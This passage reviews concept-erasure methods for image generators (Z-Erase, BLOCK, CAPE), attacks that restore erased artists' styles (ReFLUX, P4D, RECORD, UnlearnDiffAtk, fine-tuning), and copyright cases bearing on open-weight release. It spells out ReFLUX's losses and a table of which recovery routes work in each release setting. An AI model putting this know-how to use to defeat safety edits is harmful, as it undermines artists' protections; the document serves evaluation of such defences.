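Setting the attention to the artist's name to zero avoids this problem but is easy to get around. In the paper's example, the Eiffel Tower reappeared in the images when the prompt misspelled its name as "Eiffle".

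Z-Erase lets a LoRA change the shared matrices only when they process text. If $H_{\text{text}}$ and $H_{\text{image}}$ are the two groups of tokens entering a layer, the outputs are

$$H'_{\text{text}}=H_{\text{text}}(W+\Delta W),\qquad H'_{\text{image}}=H_{\text{image}}W.$$

Within this structure, Z-Erase combines ESD's loss and the attention penalty into an erasure loss, $L_{\text{erase}}$. A second loss, $L_{\text{keep}}$, measures how far the model's predictions have moved for an empty prompt and for concepts it should preserve. Training minimises $L_{\text{erase}}+\lambda L_{\text{keep}}$, and the program adjusts $\lambda$ after every step:

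$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\beta\left[\frac{L_{\text{keep}}^{(k)}-L_{\text{keep}}^{(k-1)}}{\alpha}-\varepsilon\right].$$

For styles, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.001, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. $L_{\text{keep}}$ starts at zero because an untrained LoRA changes nothing, so its changes over training add up to its current value. As long as $\lambda$ stays positive, $\lambda$ therefore equals about 100 times that value, minus 0.0001 for each step taken. Training gives more weight to the things the model should preserve as the model drifts further on them.

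The researchers tested the styles of ten artists, including Monet, Frida Kahlo and Gustave Doré, on Z-Image Turbo. The paper reports the results as classification accuracies, but they look more like CLIP similarity scores.

| Method | Erased artists (lower is better) | Preserved concepts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.6 | 27.6 |
| ESD-x | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| MACE | 26.6 | 25.8 |
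| Z-Erase | 26.1 | 26.9 |
| EraseAnything | 25.9 | 26.1 |
| UCE | 21.7 | 19.9 |

UCE had the lowest score for the erased artists, but it damaged the preserved concepts almost as much. Z-Erase preserved them best, although its lead over EraseAnything was small. On HunyuanImage-3.0, the difference between the scores for erased artists and preserved concepts was the same for both methods.

All the fine-tuning baselines in the table used Z-Erase's restriction to text tokens because they would have produced noise without it. That restriction is probably a more important contribution than the adjustable weight. The paper's attack tests cover only explicit images, so it is unknown how well Z-Erase withstands attempts to recover a style.

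The preserved concept also affects what replaces the erased style. When it was "painting", prompts for Picasso still produced paintings, and when it was "realistic", prompts for Van Gogh produced realistic scenes.

### Four models and an edit at the entrance

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (June 2026) is the widest comparison of newer models. It covers Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and two sizes of Infinity, which generates an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. Infinity still receives a fixed text embedding through cross-attention, which suits UCE's formula.

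The study introduces its own method, BLOCK, which edits the layer that passes the text encoder's output to the rest of the model. BLOCK replaces this layer with a transcoder, a small network trained to give the same output through a large set of features. For an input $x$, it computes

$$u=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}u+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where TopK keeps the 32 largest features and sets the others to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds what one feature adds to the output.

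To erase a style, the program finds the features that the artist's name activates and rewrites their columns so that the name gives the same output as an empty token. Suppose the name activates features 3 and 7 with strengths 2 and 1, and the empty token activates features 1 and 5 with strengths 0.5 and 0.8. The program replaces column 3 with 0.25 times column 1 ($w_1$), and column 7 with 0.8 times column 5 ($w_5$). The name then produces $0.5w_1+0.8w_5$, which is what the empty token produces. This also changes the output for any other word that activates feature 3 or 7, so the method depends on different styles having different features.

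FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 needed a second transcoder on the path that carries the prompt's summary. But Jiang and colleagues found that optimising the CLIP embedding barely affected FLUX's pictures, so it is unclear how much this path matters for styles. Training BLOCK for FLUX takes about 90 minutes, and erasing each concept then takes about a second.

The study tested ten styles, mostly general ones such as watercolour and pop art. Van Gogh was the only individual artist. A style classifier trained for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was almost useless on the newer models, with 2% accuracy on FLUX, so the study used the vision-language model LLaVA to judge the pictures instead. Two human raters both found the intended style in 89 pictures, and LLaVA agreed on 84 of them. This check gives little evidence of how often LLaVA reports a style that isn't there.

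The table shows the percentage of pictures in which LLaVA still recognised the erased style, whereas the paper reports the percentage in which it did not. LOCOEDIT uses a formula similar to UCE's but edits only a few layers.

| Model | No edit | UCE | LOCOEDIT | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1 | 38.2 | 58.5 | 30.4 |
| FLUX | 31.8 | 32.6 | 33.6 | 11.4 |
| Infinity-2B | 38.8 | 31.4 | 18.7 | 13.2 |
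| Infinity-8B | 63.2 | 23.3 | 19.9 | 14.6 |

On FLUX, UCE and LOCOEDIT did no better than leaving the model unedited. The paper reports a 67% success rate for UCE, but the unedited model would score 68% by the same measure. UCE also made objects less recognizable, lowering LLaVA's recognition rate from 95% to 77%. On Infinity-8B, by contrast, UCE removed most of the styles. One would expect this if UCE depends on fixed text embeddings, but its weak result on Infinity-2B shows that something else matters too.

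BLOCK erased styles best on all four models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 the researchers also tested EraseAnything, which left the style recognisable in 37% of pictures, and ConceptPrune, which left it in 48%. They didn't test ESD, saying that training it for each concept takes a lot of compute and that it is tied to U-Net models. But other researchers have used ESD on FLUX, so it is less tied to the U-Net than they suggest.

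BLOCK may work less well for lesser-known artists. When the researchers trained the transcoder on only five of the ten styles, LLaVA still recognised the other five in 47% of pictures after erasure, compared with 29% for the styles used in training. A living illustrator's name would probably be missing from the training prompts unless the developer added it.

The paper calls the edit non-removable because deleting the transcoder would break the model. But anyone with the original FLUX weights can put the old layer back.

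### ReFLUX: restoring attention to the name

*Erased, But Not Forgotten*, by Jiang and colleagues, introduces ReFLUX, an attack designed for FLUX. ReFLUX trains a LoRA on the same text matrices that EraseAnything changes, but in the opposite direction. Training takes 200 steps and adds only 3.57 MB of parameters.

The simplest attack would be to maximise attention to the erased name. This fails because a softmax weight can approach 1 but never reach it. The optimiser can always gain a little by making the underlying scores larger, so they grow without limit and the pictures break down. ReFLUX therefore adds two terms that keep the attention under control. If $a$ holds the attention weights, the loss is roughly

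$$L_{\text{attn}}=-\sum_{i\in\text{name}}a_i+\lambda_2\lVert a\rVert_2^2-\lambda_H H(a).$$

The second term penalises large values. In the third, $H$ is the entropy, which is high when attention is spread over many tokens.

A second loss trains the model's predicted velocity towards ESD's target, but with the sign reversed and a strength of 3, similar to the target in *Concept Score Relearning*. A third loss keeps the layout and unrelated content close to those in reference pictures.

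The style tests used 50 prompts each for Van Gogh and Picasso. The table gives the top-1 success rate, then the top-3 rate, in per cent.

| Artist and attack | Concept Ablation | ESD | EraseAnything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, no attack | 2 / 12 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Van Gogh, P4D | 18 / 56 | 4 / 20 | 8 / 22 |
| Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk | 24 / 60 | 2 / 24 | 8 / 20 |
| Van Gogh, ReFLUX | 20 / 68 | 4 / 22 | 10 / 28 |
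| Picasso, no attack | 0 / 18 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 14 |
| Picasso, P4D | 58 / 80 | 30 / 84 | 8 / 50 |
| Picasso, UnlearnDiffAtk | 74 / 92 | 34 / 82 | 10 / 62 |
| Picasso, ReFLUX | 68 / 100 | 30 / 90 | 14 / 74 |

ReFLUX was best or joint best in eight of the 12 comparisons, but often by only a few pictures. For styles, Ring-A-Bell was the only prompt attack that clearly transferred poorly to FLUX, although the paper argues that prompt attacks do so in general. Ring-A-Bell had almost no effect on ESD and EraseAnything. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D worked nearly as well as ReFLUX, but they take more than 20 minutes per prompt, while one ReFLUX LoRA works for every prompt about the artist. ReFLUX also changed the pictures less, with an LPIPS of 0.48 for styles, compared with 0.71 for UnlearnDiffAtk.

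### Is Van Gogh a fair test on FLUX?

Van Gogh's style returned much less often than Picasso's, as in the FLUX tests in *Concept Score Relearning*. The June 2026 study gives some support to the suspicion that FLUX never imitated Van Gogh well. LLaVA recognised the requested style in only 32% of unedited FLUX's pictures, half the rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The 32% is an average over ten styles, so it doesn't show how well FLUX imitates Van Gogh.

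The original FLUX model's weak imitation of Van Gogh can't be the whole explanation. After Concept Ablation, ReFLUX raised his top-3 rate to 68%, so an edited FLUX model can still produce pictures that this classifier associates with him. The ESD and EraseAnything edits must therefore be part of the reason their rates are much lower. The same gap between the painters appeared in the relearning tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which imitates Van Gogh well.

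The two styles may differ in how easy they are to restore and recognise. Much of Picasso's style lies in distorted shapes and bold outlines, while Van Gogh's depends more on fine brushwork. The classifier may also label many distorted figures as Picassos. Before any attack, it placed Picasso among its top three guesses more often than Van Gogh for all three erased models.

After Jiang and colleagues applied ReFLUX to the Concept Ablation model, their classifier ranked Picasso first in 68% of pictures. A similar classifier in *Concept Score Relearning*, with prompts from the same source, never ranked him first for the unedited FLUX. Unless the two classifiers behave very differently, the attacked model imitates Picasso more strongly than the original did. ReFLUX's exaggerated target may explain part of the difference, but UnlearnDiffAtk reached 74% without changing any weights, so FLUX can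 apparently produce a more recognisable Picasso than it does when prompted with his name alone.

A success rate on FLUX therefore doesn't measure how much of the original style came back. Jiang and colleagues don't report style results for the unedited FLUX, which would be the baseline. Running ReFLUX on the unedited model too would show how much of the effect is recovery and how much is exaggeration.

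## Publishing the weights of an erased model

Suppose an illustrator asks a company to stop its image model from imitating her, and the company erases her style. The company can then either run the edited model on its own servers, where customers type prompts, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Publishing the weights exposes the same edit to many more attacks.

### One edit, two releases

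Customers of a text-only service can try the illustrator's name, the titles of her works and descriptions of her technique, so results for ordinary prompts apply to the service too, including UCE's failure to suppress Van Gogh's style in one test. Customers can also paste in prompts that others have found. Outsiders can't run UnlearnDiffAtk or P4D on the erased model while the company keeps its weights secret. But Ring-A-Bell needs only the text encoder, and many models use one that is available separately, such as CLIP.

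Anyone who downloads the weights can supply learned embeddings, swap parts of the model and train it further. *Erased but Recoverable* notes that the provider has no control over such training once the model is released. The provider can't recall the file either. In December 2025 a High Court judge remarked in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) that all the versions of Stable Diffusion at issue were now "retired". Retiring a model ends the company's own use of it, but copies on other people's computers keep working.

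The table shows which ways of recovering a style are still possible in each case. The last column covers a developer who releases a model only after editing it.

| Way to recover the style | Text-only service | Open weights, original also public | Open weights, original never released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts, where the edit is weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ring-A-Bell | If the encoder is public | Yes | If the edit left the encoder unchanged |
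| UnlearnDiffAtk | No | Yes | Yes, with pictures from elsewhere |
| P4D, RECORD | No | Yes | No |
| Concept Inversion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on the artist's pictures | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning towards the original's predictions | No | Yes | No |
| Restoring an edited text encoder | No | Yes | If the unedited encoder is public |

A published edit also has to withstand attacks invented after its release, as STEREO's later failure against TINA+ shows. A company that hosts its model can edit it again when a new attack appears, but a publisher can only offer a new version and hope that people switch to it.

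The host can also leave the weights unchanged and suppress the style while the model generates an image. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* proposes a method for this, CAPE, for platforms that want to prevent imitation. When a user requests a protected style, CAPE compares related prompts to find directions in the model's activations that track the style and stay stable as the subject changes. It then weakens those directions in the keys and values of self-attention, by a different amount at each location in the image. Other prompts run on the unmodified model, so customers who request a different painter should see no difference.

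The paper justifies this approach by arguing that styles are spread more widely through a model than other concepts are. The researchers replaced each of the original model's 16 cross-attention layers in turn with the same layer from an erased model, and measured how much the concept weakened. The five most important layers accounted for 66% of the total effect for artists' styles, 70% for objects and 89% for celebrities. The side effects of erasing a style were also spread out. About 35% of the damage to 24 other concepts fell on the eight closest to the erased style and 33% on the eight most distant, compared with 39% and 29% for objects. Styles differ only slightly from objects in both tests, so the argument is stronger when styles are compared with celebrities. Even so, the results give a host some reason to avoid a permanent edit. A publisher of open weights doesn't have that option,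 because users can leave CAPE out.

### When anyone can download the original

Nearly all the models in published attacks are edited copies of Stable Diffusion or FLUX.1-dev, whose original weights are public. Someone who wants Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 has no reason to search for an adversarial prompt or spend a few minutes on relearning, because the original model produces the style when the prompt names him.

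While the original model is available, erasing a style from a copy can't stop a determined user from generating it. The erasure affects only people who use that copy, perhaps because it came with an app or because they never looked for another. Stronger attacks or defences change little about this. Attack success rates on these models are useful for measuring the edits, but they greatly overstate how much an attacker gains, since the attacker could get the style from the original without an attack.

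An older public model also weakens the protection of a newer one. Suppose the company released version 1 unedited and then releases a much better version 2 only in erased form. Users can generate pictures in the illustrator's style with version 1 and use those pictures to attack or fine-tune version 2. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with target pictures from another version of Stable Diffusion, which suggests that this could work.

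### When only the erased version exists

The 2023 claim that ESD makes a model's weights safe to distribute would matter most to a developer who has never released the original model. Outsiders then can't compare the edited model's predictions with the original's, so they can't use ESD-Attack, Concept Score Relearning, or the published versions of P4D and RECORD.

A test by Beerens and colleagues gives some idea of how much this would achieve for text attacks. Of the three attacks, only UnlearnDiffAtk works without the original model. The table shows success rates for Van Gogh's style, in per cent.

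| Erased model | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | RECORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 3.4 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 64.0 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 17.6 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 76.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 32.2 | 17.0 | 49.8 | 94.0 |
| SPM | 45.4 | 34.6 | 54.8 | 95.6 |
| UCE | 52.8 | 42.8 | 67.2 | 97.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 33.0 |

Withholding the original model may give less protection than these figures suggest. RECORD, which uses the original, succeeded on all six erased models, while UnlearnDiffAtk, which does not, did worse than no attack at all on three of them. But P4D also uses the original and stays far behind RECORD, so most of RECORD's lead must come from how it searches through tokens. An attacker could probably keep that search and replace the original's predictions with the noise error on real pictures by the artist, which is what UnlearnDiffAtk minimises. This comparison did not include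 that combination. UnlearnDiffAtk also did much better in other studies, so its low rates here are a weak basis for deciding whether to release a model.

Attacks that go beyond text depend less on the original model. An attacker can train a learned word or a LoRA on the artist's own work, collected from the web. Beerens and colleagues searched from many random starting points and found embeddings that brought back erased behaviour near every one. Their search used the original model's predictions as its target. But if such embeddings are that widespread, a publisher can't protect the model by blocking a few known ones, however an attacker finds them.

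Even if a developer erased the illustrator's style completely, other people could teach it to the published model by fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues' model, which was trained on photographs, learned painters' styles this way. A developer who had never used the illustrator's pictures would therefore face much the same problem, and no edit can guarantee that nobody will teach a published model to imitate her.

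Artists can try to make their pictures harder to learn from by using Glaze, which adds small changes that people barely notice but that lead a model to learn a different style. Gandikota and colleagues point out that these changes can't remove a style a model has already learned. They also don't protect pictures that were posted online without them, so Glaze helps most with work an artist hasn't published yet.

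Withholding the original model also has a drawback for the artist, because independent researchers have trouble checking the edit without it. They can't measure how well the model imitated her before the edit, and audits such as SAE-Audit need the original's activations. She would have to rely on the company's account of how much it removed.

### Reasons to release an erased model anyway

An edit that users can reverse may still change what most of them do. If the illustrator's name no longer produces her style by default, someone typing a plain prompt into an app would have to learn that an add-on exists, find it and install it to get the style back. Attack studies measure how often a determined user succeeds, but not how many users would try. An edit that attacks defeat 90% of the time could still prevent most imitations if few people attack it, or hardly any if a shared file makes the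 attack effortless.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the closest real example of such a change in defaults, although Stability AI didn't produce it by erasing styles. When the company released the model in November 2022, artists' names had much less effect than in earlier versions, mainly because a new text encoder connected many names less strongly with a style. Users particularly missed being able to imitate Greg Rutkowski, a painter of fantasy scenes whose name had been one of the most popular additions to prompts. Typing his name no longer reproduced his style, but hobbyists later trained a LoRA on it and shared the small file, which restored the imitation for anyone who looked for it.

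How well an edit protects an artist probably depends on the artist's popularity. Rutkowski had so many admirers among users that someone was almost bound to make the file. Users might never make one for an illustrator with a small following, so the same reversible edit could protect her better.

Other reasons to honour an artist's request don't depend on the number of imitations. The company stops offering her name as a feature of its product, and a user who restores the style has to do so deliberately. She may care about both, even if she knows the edit isn't permanent.

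However, this may harm other artists, because erasing one style can also damage the model's ability to reproduce others. A developer who honours erasure requests should check the effect on artists who made none.

Before release, the company can test whether an artist's name still produces the artist's style in ordinary prompts, and it can tell the artist the result. For ESD or UCE, the evidence doesn't support telling the artist, "We have removed your style from the model." An artist who believed that might stop looking for imitations or give up other remedies.

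### Is a style protected?

Copyright protects particular works but generally not an artist's style. A new picture doesn't infringe an illustrator's copyright merely because it imitates her style. The distinction is hard to apply when the picture also reproduces her characters or a composition from one of her works.

Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt rely on this distinction in a pending lawsuit that EVOX Productions brought over about 104,000 car photographs. In October 2026 they argued that their models' outputs copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

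The artists' 2023 complaint in *Andersen v. Stability AI* objected to images generated "in the style" of artists, according to Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data. In October 2023, Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed most of the claims and let the artists revise them. The court's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024) lists among the plaintiffs Rutkowski and Kelly McKernan, whose style Gandikota and colleagues erased in their user study.

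The artists also have claims against Midjourney, another image-generation company, under the Lanham Act, the main US trade mark law. This law can cover a false suggestion that an artist endorses a product, or a distinctive look that buyers use to identify who made something. These claims are the closest in the case to what style erasure changes, and they proceed only against Midjourney, which offers its models as a service.

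An erased model may therefore be unable to produce a style that anyone could lawfully imitate, yet still be able to reproduce a protected picture. Gandikota and colleagues saw no direct copies of specific works by the five modern artists and topics they studied. But their experiment with *The Starry Night* shows that an edit can remove a painting without removing the painter's style. A developer worried about copyright would need to test for copies of individual works, which the usual style classifiers don't do.

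### Are the weights a copy?

The larger legal question for anyone who publishes a model is whether its weights are themselves a copy of the pictures used to train it. If they are, distributing them could infringe copyright even if no one ever generates an image.

Getty Images, a photo agency, argued in the High Court of Justice in London that Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy" into the United Kingdom by making Stable Diffusion available there. If Getty had won, downloading any model trained on unlicensed works could have become an infringement in the UK, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim on 4 November 2025 (*Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, 2025).

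Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, quotes her reasoning at length. She held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". It made no difference that the company had copied pictures to train the model. Getty had argued that the weights didn't need to contain a reproduction of any of its works, because training had involved copying, and it didn't claim that they contained one.

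The evidence included the sizes of the LAION-5B dataset, about 220 terabytes, and of the weights of an early Stable Diffusion model, 3.44 gigabytes. The dataset has about five billion pictures, which leaves less than one byte of weights per picture, so the model can't have stored them all, though it could have stored a few. According to a technical summary that both sides accepted, a single picture has little influence on the weights, but pictures that recur in the training data are a special case. Famous paintings recur often, while a little-known illustrator's pictures may appear only once or twice.

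The judge allowed Getty to appeal. In her High Court ruling of December 2025, she called the issue "novel and important" and accepted that reasonable lawyers might disagree about it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to put its case to the Court of Appeal. The High Court's answer is therefore not a settled basis for publishing a model. Tobitt's *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (2025) reported that Getty's separate case against Stability AI in the United States was continuing in late 2025.

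In California, Judge Orrick was more open to the opposite view when he let the artists' copyright claims go forward in August 2024. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) reports that he accepted that a model might contain works as "algorithmic or mathematical representations". He was deciding only whether the artists had stated a plausible claim, and judges assume the alleged facts are true when they decide that.

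On the High Court's view, the original weights aren't an infringing copy, so the edit isn't needed to make them lawful in this respect. The edit might matter if a court found that a model contained a copy. Justice Smith relied on an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, for the principle that an article stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy. A developer relying on that principle would have to show that the edit had removed the work from the weights. An edit that only stops the artist's name from working in prompts would be poor evidence of that.

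Beerens and colleagues conclude from their attacks that erased models still hold information derived from copyrighted pictures, which they think has important consequences for copyright law. The technical point is plausible, but the legal consequences don't follow directly from it. Justice Smith accepted that training leaves patterns in the weights, but held that such patterns aren't copies. Recovering Van Gogh's style from an erased model also doesn't show that the model contains any particular painting.

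### Does suppressing output answer a claim about training?

A company copies pictures to train a model before it has any weights to edit. If that copying was unlawful, erasing a style afterwards doesn't undo it. Erasure could still matter in the United States, where courts weighing fair use consider the effect on the market for the original work. A developer might argue that an edited model competes less with an illustrator, who could reply that users can restore her style in minutes.

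Sookman and Lewis Silkin both report that Getty dropped its claim against Stability AI about outputs after the company blocked the prompts in question. Filtering what users typed resolved that part of the dispute without erasing anything from the weights. Such a filter works only where the company controls the input, so it wouldn't have worked for a model running on somebody else's computer.

Getty abandoned its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. The judge insisted that her order record how those claims had ended, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided them. The case therefore does not settle whether training on copyrighted pictures is lawful in the UK, or whether suppressing the output would help.

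When a model's weights are open, the publisher's liability may also depend on what users do. Under US law, a company can be liable for inducing infringement if it distributes a product in order to help others infringe. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) quotes Judge Orrick as saying that the nature of one claim depends on how Stable Diffusion "is implemented by users other than Stability itself". A publisher might cite an erasure as evidence that it didn't want users to copy an artist's work. That argument would be weaker if the publisher knew from published research how easily users could reverse the edit.

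NYU JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, called the August 2024 ruling a significant win for the artists, but they have yet to prove their case. Judge Orrick set a new schedule on 28 September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. At a hearing on 29 September 2027, originally planned for November 2026, he will hear arguments on whether the plaintiffs may represent a larger group of artists and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. The copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway are still pending, and the case has no trial date.
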